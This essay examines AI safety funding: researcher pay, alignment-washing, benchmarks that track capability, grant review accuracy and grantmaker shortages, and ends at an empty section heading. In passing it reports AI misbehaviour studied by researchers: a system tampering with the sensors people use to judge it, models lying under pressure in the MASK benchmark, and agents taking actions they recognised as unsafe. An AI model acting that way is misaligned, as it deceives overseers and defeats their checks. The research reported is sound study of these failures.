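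Pay also affects which work outside experts choose. The fellowships on Claude's reasoning recruit scientists, philosophers, economists and lawyers, many of whom have skills that safety research needs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships*, the fellows build tests and training environments for problems that Claude still handles badly. This work mostly makes the model more capable. A safety fellow earns about $65,000 over the same four months. But Anthropic's residents earn about as much as the reasoning fellows, so senior people at the company don't obviously earn more for one kind of work than for the other.

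### The dispute over joining AI companies

Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy in October 2025, after nearly seven years, to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he says he thinks this may be the best way for him to help, because the work suits his skills and the stakes are rising. He also wanted to see firsthand the decisions he had been writing about.

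He took the job even though he thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also admits a strong objection to his own job, which is that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much.

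Some of Carlsmith's critics think Anthropic does more harm than good by speeding up the race to build powerful AI. He believes it probably does more good than harm, for example by setting safety practices that others copy and sharing evidence of danger, but he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that a person can do good at a company that is harmful overall. That seems right for someone whose work would not otherwise get done, but less convincing for someone the company could easily replace.

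Others would rather people worked on restraining AI development from outside. Carlsmith agrees that restraint is extremely important but thinks the field also needs to learn how to make systems safe, which is the work a pause would allow time for. Defenders of Anthropic also argue that if the company slowed down alone, its less worried rivals would be pleased and could recruit more easily.

The most important objection here is that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent. Researchers who work together may come to think alike and hesitate to criticise their employer, and the whole field suffers if one company goes wrong. Carlsmith thinks the concern is real and says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on making it slightly worse. His choice may be reasonable for one person with unusual skills, but hundreds of such choices, each reasonable on its own, can leave government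 institutes and nonprofits with few people able to check the companies' claims.

Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest about equity. One asked why someone who might have to say a model is unsafe should stand to lose a lot of money by saying so. He replied that the conflict is real but that he would accept the equity for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family. Another Anthropic employee said equity hardly affects their decisions, and a reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them.

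Carlsmith warns that paying safety staff less to avoid this conflict could push people towards capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. He thinks many strong researchers care somewhat about safety and also about money, and for them equal pay may decide which job they take. He also raises the option of paying safety staff the same total in cash. That looks like the best option because it removes their stake in the share price without making safety work less attractive, though they could still fear losing a well-paid job.

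The argument has become angrier since he wrote. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human control. They included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left the company in September over safety. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to maintain its concern for safety as it grew beyond 5,000 people. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remains committed to making companies compete on safety.

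Neither side has good figures on where trained people end up. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's safety fellowship since early 2025, and Anthropic says over 35 per cent of past fellows later joined the company to work on safety. If that share applied to all 200, about 70 would have joined, well above the 40 technical safety staff McAleese counted there in September 2025. At least 40 per cent of fellows got full-time offers from Anthropic, but the difference between the two percentages does not show how many went into capabilities work, because the figures may cover different cohorts and some people turn offers down.

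If 80 per cent of MATS's older alumni work on AI safety, as its figures indicate, at most about 20 per cent can work purely on capabilities, and that 20 per cent must also include people who are studying, looking for work or doing something unrelated. But the alumni may have decided for themselves what counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways and also easier to sell, so two people doing that job could classify it differently. MATS and Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing their alumni's employers and teams, with names removed.

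## How funders try to tell good research from alignment-washing

Alignment-washing means presenting work as alignment research when it does little for alignment. Safetywashing is the equivalent term for AI safety in general. Both words are modelled on "greenwashing", as when a hotel asks guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet and saves money on laundry. Two people doing the same job at an AI company can disagree about whether it is safety work, and funders face the same disagreement in the applications they read.

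Critics use the word for at least four different things:

- Someone knows that a project has little to do with safety and relabels it to win praise or money.
- A researcher sincerely works on a problem whose solution would not make advanced AI any safer.
- A project does a little for safety and much more to make models powerful or easy to sell.
- The critic disagrees with the researcher about where the danger lies.

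A funder has reason to find out why a project looks like alignment-washing. A sincere researcher may change the work after hearing why it can't help, but an applicant who relabels old work will reword the next application to suit whatever the funder rewards. If a project mainly improves capabilities, a company would probably pay for it anyway, so a grant adds little. And if the critic and the researcher simply disagree, the funder has to decide who is right or support both.

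### Whether the word is an accusation

LessWrong readers argued about alignment-washing after a critic objected to two of six papers from Anthropic's fellowship. A defender conceded that one paper was not mainly about safety and that another served both safety and capabilities, but thought this a good ratio. The defender argued that research often leads somewhere unexpected and that fellows should be able to publish interesting findings. The defender also estimated that capabilities receives about 30 times as much investment as safety, so a fellow's small contribution to it would hardly matter. The reply was that applicants to a safety programme would want to know in advance that their work might contribute to capabilities, and that branding capabilities research as safety research is a central case of safetywashing.

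The defender answered that washing requires intent, so "accidental safetywashing" is as odd as accidental first-degree murder. A second defender, who knew some of the researchers, called the word a personal attack. The supervisors had come from the safety community and seemed to care about it, so error was a simpler explanation than warped motives.

An opponent replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming either. A scientist at a tobacco company can honestly come to believe things that suit the company. On this view, safetywashing is research so skewed by an employer's incentives that its mistakes keep favouring the employer. The opponent thought that, with billions of dollars at stake, readers should be free to consider that possibility without meeting a higher standard of proof.

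This definition better reflects how people deceive themselves, but it is hard to apply to any one paper because a skewed mistake looks like an honest one. A funder wouldn't need to guess what researchers were thinking, but it would have to check whether the errors across many of a team's papers mostly run in one direction. It could also ask whether the team has ever published a result that cost its employer money or delayed a product.

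A discussion on the EA Forum raised another problem. Outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so people could accuse anyone who prefers a different approach of alignment-washing. A commenter described a researcher who is unconvinced that AI will cause human extinction and works instead on faulty medical systems or misaligned weapons. That researcher makes AI safer but may still face the accusation. The original poster accepted the concern and suggested more specific terms, such as "existential safety". A funder can avoid much of this dispute by asking applicants which harm their work would prevent, and how.

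### Why good alignment research is hard to recognise

A malaria charity can count cases after each grant, but alignment funders can't yet test whether a method works on the AI systems that most worry researchers, because those systems don't exist. A method that works on today's models may fail on one that can outthink its supervisors, and by the time anyone finds out, it may be too late to fund something else.

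A correct result can also be irrelevant. In a LessWrong debate about public funding, one participant argued that more money and more secure posts should help alignment, citing France, which has many secure, publicly funded posts in mathematics and, by the participant's count, 13 of 66 Fields Medals. Another reader replied that mathematics is much easier to judge, since anyone with the training can verify a proof. An alignment paper may contain a valid proof about an idealised agent that no real system resembles. For instance, the proof that two FairBots cooperate is correct whether or not any AI system reasons like a FairBot.

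People who can't judge work directly fall back on reputation. Senior researchers then decide what is good, and newcomers rise by agreeing with them and eventually replace them. One participant in the debate expected that if alignment received $100 billion a year, useless projects would make up more than 90 per cent of the field, because it has nothing like a clinical trial. When a government pours money into cancer research, projects also multiply faster than good ideas, but trials eventually show which drugs work.

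A third reader offered machine learning as a counterexample. The field is huge and gets much of its money from the public, yet it still makes progress, perhaps because experiments give quick answers and the top conferences reject about three-quarters of papers. The reply was that quick answers are missing where the danger is greatest, because if everyone can see a failure coming, people will fix it without special research. If that is right, funders who back only work with quick feedback will neglect what matters most, but they have little protection against nonsense if they back work without it.

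### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, who had reported the 2023 funding shortage, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

In his main example, two new researchers, Alice and Bob, enter the field through a programme such as MATS or with a small grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob has small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him.

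Nobody here acted dishonestly. Alice was right to stop, Bob believes in his work, and the funders backed the person who had something to show. But when people across a whole field make the same choices, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob, whether or not debate was worth studying.

Wentworth thinks many newcomers turn away even earlier. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors that tell people whether it is behaving well, which would make their feedback useless for training or testing it. She can't see where to begin, so she flinches, returns to an easier version of the problem, and finds reasons for doing so afterwards. Wentworth applies the same logic to companies, arguing that a chief executive who wants to race ahead will adopt whichever theory of safety seems to permit it.

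The weakness of Wentworth's argument is that it assumes most researchers are working on the wrong problems, a claim he supports only by linking to other posts. He admits that selection would favour easy problems even if those were the right ones to work on. He also lists researchers' defences of their work, for example that a simplified problem may still yield useful progress, or that making near-term AI safe will help with the harder problem later. He treats these as rationalisations, but researchers could have a motive to believe them and still be right.

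Anthropic's automated researchers beat human proposals on well-defined alignment problems, which gives some support to the hope of getting help from AI. Wentworth could fairly answer that well-defined problems are easier to work on but may not be the ones that matter most.

Other alignment researchers make the reverse complaint, that theorists protect their ideas from refutation by calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" and making no prediction that anyone can test before very powerful AI arrives. Someone who has worked on the core of the problem for three years without results may be close to a breakthrough or may be stuck, like Alice, without having noticed yet, and outsiders can't tell which.

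Wentworth blames recruitment through student clubs and would prefer people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist. He says they tend to see ways to start on problems that leave others stuck. His evidence is his impression of people he has met, including those at a theory conference.

His example also suggests a cheaper change. Alice's explanation of why her approach failed could save the next person several months. If funders treated a clear explanation like hers as a good result and gave her another grant because of it, she would have less reason to act like Bob.

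### Checking safety tests against capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) drew nearly the opposite lesson. They think the field has trusted verbal arguments too much and should use measurement to decide what counts as safety research. They define safetywashing as presenting capability improvements as safety advances, and they looked for benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) that make this easy.

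They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They put every test on the same scale and used principal component analysis to find the single weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. It captured 71 per cent of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capability score. They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

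correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models, and the formula assumes no ties. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 80 per cent. The table gives some of the real results, with every test scored so that higher means safer.

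| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
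| GCG | Resists a type of automated attack | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5 per cent. TruthfulQA scores therefore track general ability about as closely as maths scores on one entrance test track those on the other. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, so a company could improve its "safety" scores by training a bigger model.

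The choice of measure can matter as much as the subject. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and says it is 90 per cent sure judges its own reliability perfectly, and so does one that is right 60 per cent of the time and says it is 60 per cent sure. Yet the Brier score, a common measure of such judgement on which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, because it also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy alone.

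The study names three sources of safetywashing. Companies do it for public relations. Readers assume that a paper from a safety team or a famous safety researcher must be about safety. Researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to please grantmakers.

Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. A test that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero. A high correlation shows that a property will probably improve as models become more capable, not that it is unimportant. The study also covers only areas with established benchmarks, which leaves out work such as detecting hidden behaviours planted in a model. Some of the researchers had helped build tests that they assessed, though one of these, ETHICS, did badly.

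*Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?* goes too far when it calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for research on machine learning. MT-Bench measures whether people like a chatbot's answers. Its correlation with capability is little evidence of whether a much more capable system would pursue its designers' goals, which is the question the theorists ask. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, more modestly calls correlations "a good first step" towards learning which problems will remain as models grow.

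A later and better test, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), measures honesty separately from knowledge. A model is pressured to lie about a fact and then asked about the same fact neutrally. It counts as lying if its statement under pressure contradicts its neutral answer, even if the neutral answer is mistaken. Across 27 models, training compute correlated with accuracy at 87.3 per cent and with honesty at −59.9 per cent. A truthfulness test that rewarded only knowledge would not have detected this decline in honesty.

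Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program that always answers "unsafe" would beat five of 21 real models on one test of whether models can spot dangerous behaviour by AI agents. They also found that a strong negative correlation between two safety tests across seven models (−0.64) vanished across 18 models (+0.02), so a funder should be wary of any correlation that rests on a handful of models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79 per cent reduce safety to pass or fail, which ignores how much harm each failure would do. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in several tests, agents recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway.

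Applicants who promise to raise a safety score should test their method on a fixed model and report how its general ability changed. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers tend to drop this kind of rule once a benchmark becomes popular, but a funder can make the rule a condition of the grant.

### What imitators do to a funder's success rate

Even fairly accurate reviewers make many mistakes when good proposals are rare. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are good, and that reviewers correctly judge 80 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent of the bad ones. They approve 16 good proposals and, by mistake, 16 of the 80 bad ones. Half of what they fund is good:

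good share of grants = (g × a) ÷ (g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − b))

In this formula, g is the share of proposals that are good, a is the share of good ones that reviewers approve, and b is the share of bad ones they reject.

Now suppose that new money attracts imitators who have learned the field's vocabulary. The funder gets 400 proposals, of which the same 20 are good, so g falls from 20 to 5 per cent. The reviewers are as accurate as before, but only 17 per cent of the proposals they approve are good.

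| Proposals and review | Good ones approved | Bad ones approved | Good share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 proposals, one review | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 400 proposals, one review | 16 | 76 | 17% |
| 400 proposals, two independent reviews, both must approve | 13 | 15 | 46% |
| 400 proposals, one review that rejects 95% of bad ones | 16 | 19 | 46% |

Supporting the same 16 good projects now takes 92 grants instead of 32, or nearly three times the money. If the funder can afford only 32 grants and chooses among the approved proposals at random, it will support about six good projects instead of 16. So a large increase in funding could leave the field with less good research per dollar, and a funder whose own budget hasn't grown could support less good research in total.

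A second independent review repairs most of the damage but rejects three more good projects. Getting better at recognising bad proposals does as well without rejecting those three. All these rates are made up, and no funder has published its actual rates. Real proposals also aren't simply good or bad.

### How funders check proposals

In a detailed investigation, a grantmaker reads the applicant's earlier work, questions them and talks to people who think the project is a mistake. This method is the most likely to reveal that a result would be correct but useless, but it also takes the most time, and grantmakers are in short supply. In the LessWrong debate about public funding, one participant argued that private funders understood the problem well enough to take it seriously before it was fashionable, whereas most politicians understand almost nothing about it. A commenter who had talked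 to funders replied that most of their decisions rest on "superficial markers" and that grantmakers rarely look closely at technical details. The commenter suspected that handing out money more evenly, as MATS does, would not do much worse. Both were giving impressions, but a funder could test the question for its own grants by having a second grantmaker review a sample without seeing the first decision.

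The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks several recommenders to assess applications. This works like the second review in the table only if the recommenders judge independently. One recommender told an applicant from Washington, "I was mainly deferring to what DC people told me." If three recommenders defer to the same contact, the fund gets only one opinion. The fund passes on recommenders' comments anonymously and lets applicants respond once, which gives them some chance to correct a mistake.

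At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may add scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. Averaging works less well in alignment, where experts disagree about the problem, than in fields where they agree. If one manager scores a proposal +5 and another scores it −1, it averages 2 and fails, while a proposal that both score +3 passes. The fund says it wants managers with different principles, but averaging favors proposals that none of them strongly dislikes.

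Funders can avoid this by delegating, which means giving a trusted researcher a budget to spend as they see fit. The researcher may know capable people who have no reputation yet, and can back an unpopular idea without persuading a committee. They may also back their friends and their own line of research, and nobody can stop them. Funders who use several delegates can at least compare their records after a few years.

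References are easy to obtain, but a famous referee can make an ordinary capabilities project look like safety research, which is the "safety by association" that Ren and colleagues describe. One proposed remedy is a competition in which judges compare two anonymous proposals and decide which deals better with each possible safety problem. In a small field, though, judges will often guess who wrote the proposals, and hiding the names also hides the applicants' records, which are useful evidence.

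A funder that starts with small grants can learn from the work itself. Suppose the 32 projects approved in the original example cost $500,000 each. Funding them all costs $16 million, or $1 million for each of the 16 good ones. If the funder first gives each project $50,000 and then reviews them again with the same accuracy, about 13 good and 3 bad projects receive the remaining $450,000. The total falls to $8.8 million, or about $690,000 for each good project completed.

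But a review after six months tends to reward visible progress, which is how Bob outlasted Alice. If the good projects are harder, the funder might keep only 40 per cent of them at the second review, and 60 per cent of the bad ones. Each good project completed would then cost about $1.4 million, so the funder would have done better without the second review.

Once the work is finished, funders can also check whether it changed what anyone else did. For example, a company may have adopted a method, or another team may have given up an approach after reading why it fails. This is more useful than counting citations, which mostly measures what other researchers find interesting.

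### The argument over written scoring rules

In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, accused the main AI safety funders of choosing grants by intuition. He had looked up the staff of five of them, including Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, and found nobody who had assessed grants at a traditional foundation. He said none of the five scored most governance applications against written criteria.

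He had run grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A housing programme there could earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Applicants knew the rules in advance and could see everyone's score afterwards. By contrast, when Open Philanthropy rejected his group by letter, it expressed doubts about the group's "political aptitudes" without explaining how it had judged them.

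He had an obvious grievance, because these funders had turned his group down and it was closing for lack of money. His description was also somewhat unfair to some of them. Open Philanthropy publishes criteria for governance grants, including the applicant's record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, though it weighs them "holistically". Longview Philanthropy, another of the five, says its recommendations to donors include numerical predictions.

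One of the funders' staff worried that applicants would chase the targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of pointless meetings if the rules rewarded meetings with congressional staff. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria. Another manager there had once liked the idea of measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. He had since decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly have to make their best guess.

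The critic replied that restaurant inspectors publish their checklists and nobody complains, because washing the dishes really does make food safer. That argument works well for advocacy, where a group either helped to draft a bill or didn't, but less well for alignment research, where experts can't agree on which work makes AI safer. A rule that rewarded papers or improved benchmark scores would always favour Bob, and would show imitators exactly what to write.

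His better argument is that nobody, including the grantmaker, can criticise a standard that exists only in the grantmaker's head. Funders could address this and still use their judgement by writing down, before each grant, how likely they think a few specific results are. For example, a grantmaker might give a 70 per cent chance that another team will use the method within two years. That forecast's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.09 if another team does and 0.49 if none does, while a forecast of 50 per cent would score 0.25 either way. After 50 grants, the funder would know whose forecasts to trust, at least about results that arrive within a few years.

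Forecasts about funded projects don't reveal which good proposals a funder rejected. In the original example, reviewers turned down 68 proposals, four of which were good. Some rejected applicants find money elsewhere and do the work. A funder could look them up two years later and ask someone who doesn't know which applicants it funded to judge their results alongside those of its grantees.

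## Whether there are too few grantmakers

Nearly every way of telling good proposals from bad ones takes a grantmaker's time. In March 2019 the essay *EA is vetting-constrained* argued that effective altruism's money was going unspent while capable people looked for work, because grantmakers had too little of that time. In 2026 staff at the largest AI safety funder made a similar complaint about their own field.

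The 2019 essay was anonymous because its writer didn't want to harm projects that the funders he was criticising might support. *Collection of constraints in EA* (Agarwalla, 2020) attributes it to Toon Alfrink. He accepted that high standards explained some refusals, but he proposed expanding vetting. One start-up reached the interview stage with a funder, then learned that the funder lacked the expertise to judge its project and relied on references instead.

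A reader replied that whether there is a shortage of vetting depends on the funder's standards. A funder with no standards needs no vetters, and one with impossibly high standards would approve nothing however many it hired. The same situation can therefore be described as too few grantmakers or too high a bar.

Claire Zabel, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, thought the essay was roughly right but that vetting was only part of the problem. She thought the easy grants had already been made and each further one needed more work, such as advising an inexperienced team or steering a project towards something more useful. Another commenter thought senior specialists' time was the scarcest resource. A grantmaker who can't judge an alignment proposal has to ask one of them, so hiring more grantmakers would partly mean more questions for the same few experts.

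### How many there are and what they do

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff investigate and recommend AI safety grants worldwide. He had just left Coefficient Giving, where he was a grantmaker for two and a half years, to join another funder. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The estimate rose to between 70 and 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar positions.

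The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from August 2026, lists about 110 staff at 11 funders. This is probably more than the number of grantmakers, because it includes some staff who don't investigate grants. The bulletin's figures are often best guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives to another.

| Funder | AI safety staff | Expected giving in 2026 | Giving per staff member |
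|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 70 | $1bn | $14m |
| Longview Philanthropy | 13 | $350m | $27m |
| Macroscopic | 8 | $100m | $13m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 8 | $30m | $4m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | $250m | $125m |
| Manifund | 1 | $6m | $6m |

The amount per person varies by a factor of about 30, partly because the funders work differently. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. It needed only one member of staff because it lets outside "regrantors" make their own decisions. Coefficient Giving listed 226 grants that year, averaging about $1.8 million.

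Grantmakers can do more than accept or reject an application. Hazell describes asking applicants to expand one part of a budget and cut another, changing the length of the grant, or making the second half depend on a milestone. The grantmaker then has to persuade senior colleagues, who know less about the subject. Renewals can be quick, but some grantmakers use them to help a group find staff or plan something larger.

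Instead of waiting for applications, an active grantmaker identifies something the field lacks, designs a project to supply it, finds a founder and persuades that person to take the money. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* gave examples of such gaps, including software that would help AI companies detect and block model theft. The organisation had received no promising applications for most of the work it wanted to fund. Hazell guesses that he also spent a third of his time on other work, such as hiring, making introductions and writing strategy memos.

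### What one more grantmaker would add

In May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he said, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The job description, Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, gives a lower figure of more than $10 million a year as the average for each grantmaker. (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks.)

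These figures measure how much money a grantmaker moves, which can differ a lot from how much value the grantmaker adds. Two grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Half of that, $35 million, would meet Muehlhauser's estimate with a single grant. But Redwood is well known, and a colleague would probably have renewed its funding otherwise. A grantmaker who spent the year starting one new $3 million organisation would have moved less than a tenth as much money and might have added more value.

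Scott Alexander objected that he could name five organisations able to use another $10 million each. He also noted that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people like him for a month or two to recommend millions of dollars in grants. He argued that if they do this well, the work is easy and Coefficient Giving could do the same, but if the work is hard, they may be doing harm and should stop.

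Muehlhauser replied that the two funders do different work. As far as he knew, the fund made nearly all its grants in response to applications, while his team's new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. He said he was happy to fund many of the groups the fund supports. He had private information that made him doubtful about some others, and he wondered whether recommenders with more time would have chosen them. A reader suggested that he share such information with the fund.

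His answer avoids the dilemma but weakens the original appeal. If Coefficient Giving could give another $50 million to known groups tomorrow, a shortage of staff doesn't fully explain why the money is unspent. The organisation is also waiting for projects that it expects to do more good per dollar. That may be wise, but it means a new grantmaker's value depends on finding such projects, and the $30 million figure doesn't help much in judging that.

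Marcus Abramovitch tried to test whether there is a shortage by dividing his estimate of 1,400 people in the field by 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 people for each. If an average organisation has about ten staff, each grantmaker covers roughly three organisations. Many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and need no grants. Another commenter thought the ratio looked low compared with that in fields such as space technology, where applications can run to 75 pages.

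The Coefficient Giving employee who writes as "cb" answered that the useful comparison is between the number of grantmakers and the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded, and that bringing such people in was one of the team's top priorities. Abramovitch was unconvinced, because some people would say that nearly everyone alive could work on AI safety with enough funding, so the ratio could justify any number of grantmakers. He also thought a surplus of money could be a reason for grantmakers to leave and run projects themselves.

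"cb" is right that existing staff are the wrong group to count, since a field with many good unfunded projects could have a low ratio and still need more grantmakers. But nobody has counted the people who could do useful work if funded. Coefficient Giving could support the claim that there are too few grantmakers by publishing how many proposals it rejected or delayed only because nobody had time to investigate them. Hazell says he regularly saw this happen to proposals that were plausibly good enough, but he gives no number.

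### Turning away most of 1,500 applicants

The hiring round covered at least ten posts in five teams, including biosecurity. Coefficient Giving set a deadline of 17 May, then extended it to 24 May because it had received too few applications. In late June a rejected applicant posted an email in which Coefficient Giving said it had received over 1,500 applications and could advance only a fraction of them.

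The person who posted the email concluded that the shortage was imaginary. Another commenter had argued in May that if an employer has even one qualified applicant for a critical post but leaves it empty over "fit", the employer isn't constrained by talent and is playing status games. This commenter also suspected that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline to make its rejection rate look more impressive.

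No evidence supports the suspicion about the deadline. The employer could have received hundreds of applications from generalists but too few from specialists it wanted, such as fluent Mandarin speakers with a background in Chinese politics. Many applications may also have arrived in the final days. A pool of 1,500 applicants can also contain fewer than ten suitable people.

The charge about empty posts has some support, because Muehlhauser said that the team routinely hires fewer people than it planned. When a strong candidate declines, the post often stays empty because no other candidate meets the hiring bar. He gave managers' limited time as one of several reasons for the high bar. In a 2025 advert, Coefficient Giving had already described leadership capacity as an increasingly important constraint.

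But by his own numbers, this is a weak reason to leave a post empty. If a manager who would otherwise move $50 million a year spends a fifth of her time training a new hire, she moves $10 million less, while the hire moves $30 million. Even a hire who moved half that would more than make up for the manager's lost time. A commenter suggested that the organisation hire more managers. It was trying to, but experienced managers who know the field are scarce everywhere in AI safety.

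The better defence of the hiring bar is the risk of mistakes. A manager can check a junior researcher's paper before publication, but Hazell points out that a grantmaker's bad decision is harder for a busy manager to spot and does more harm. One commenter thought Coefficient Giving's past grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight, and a funder might leave a post empty to avoid that kind of error. Even so, for the same reason as with fellowships, selection for these posts can't be precise enough for the best rejected candidate to be much worse than the last one hired. Hazell himself thinks Coefficient Giving has probably made mistakes by hiring too slowly.

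The shortage could be real despite the 1,500 applications, but it depends partly on a standard the employer chose. Applicants also have a fair complaint about the advertising. Coefficient Giving "strongly" encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether they were qualified, but the email then said that successful candidates had stood out for meaningful previous involvement in AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. If each application took three hours, the 1,500 applicants spent more than two working years on them in total.

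Alexander says he no longer urges suitable friends to answer such appeals. He had understood from an earlier comment by Hazell that the job required about six years' experience. Muehlhauser and Hazell corrected this, and Muehlhauser named four colleagues the team hired as new graduates or around the time of graduate school. In September another reader said all four had attended Harvard or Oxford, which a graduate of a less famous university would want to know before applying.

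### When more grantmakers help

In July Aaron Scher, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, asked when a funder would ever say it had enough grantmakers. He listed four combinations of money and strong applicants.

| Strong applicants | Money | What grantmakers can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Little | Choose carefully, which may not take many people |
| Many | Plenty | Approve more with a lower bar, or hire to handle the volume and stop harmful projects |
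| Few | Little | Raise money or move into other work |
| Few | Plenty | Create good projects if they can, or move into other work |

Scher thought the last row came closest to Coefficient Giving's position. In that situation, more people reading applications would find little worth approving, so the case for hiring depends on whether grantmakers can get good projects started. He suspected that this was very hard, as most field-building had been in his experience, and he had seen no evidence that justified confidence that grantmakers could do it.

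Coefficient Giving's staff seem to describe two different rows of the table. Hazell describes good proposals waiting in a queue, which fits the second row, where more reviewers would help immediately. Muehlhauser describes gaps that attract no good applications, which fits the last row. Both accounts can be true of different subjects, and a new grantmaker could work on either problem.

However, Coefficient Giving closed its open call for AI governance proposals to free staff for active grantmaking, and a funder that stops inviting applications will receive fewer good ones. Its open call for projects that help people move into high-impact careers drew so many good applications that it funded far more than it had planned, giving about $13 million to 28 organisations. Careers advice groups are easier to start than groups that build treaty-verification technology, so this result may not carry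 over to AI governance, but it is still a reason to try an open call before assuming that good applicants don't exist.

### Whether active grantmaking works

Muehlhauser says that active grantmaking has had "strong success" but doesn't name the organisations it created. Hazell says that many of the best results he knows of are too sensitive to publish. His main public example is the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. That was an excellent grant, but the students already had the idea and were working on it. The grant shows the value of backing unproven people early, and a funder can also do that by reading applications.

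The best numbers are for grantmakers in general. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team roughly tripled in a year, while its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. The team judged that each dollar still did about as much good, which suggests that it had not been running out of good projects when it was smaller. But the team was assessing its own recent grants, few of which can have finished, and it did not separate the projects it had created from those that had applied for funding.

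There are also reasons to doubt active grantmaking. A commenter who had worked with start-up incubators said it was usually better to found one organisation oneself than to get others to found a couple, because a vision is hard to pass on and people talented enough to carry it out are usually busy with something just as good. Another could list several apparent successes but thought the overall evidence was confused and that experience in business might count against the approach.

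How much a new organisation has to achieve to justify the effort of creating it depends on what the grantmaker would otherwise have done. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt takes a grantmaker 26 weeks and one in three succeeds. Each success then takes 78 weeks on average, enough to investigate 39 applications at two weeks each. If most of those applications would have been renewals that a colleague could approve, the new organisation is easily worth the time. If they would have included ten good projects that nobody else would fund, it has to be worth more than all ten.

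To replace these made-up figures with real ones, Coefficient Giving would need to list every attempt, including searches that never found a founder, and the staff time each took. A list of only the successes would be of little use in deciding whether to hire more people to search. After three years, outside researchers could compare the organisations that came out of these attempts with groups of similar size that had applied for money themselves.

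Coefficient Giving is now running a larger trial, *Project Tailwind*, which is a public call for founders of ambitious AI safety organisations. The project also uses talent scouts, direct approaches, pitch days and a bounty for successful referrals. It has not reported any results.

### What has changed since May

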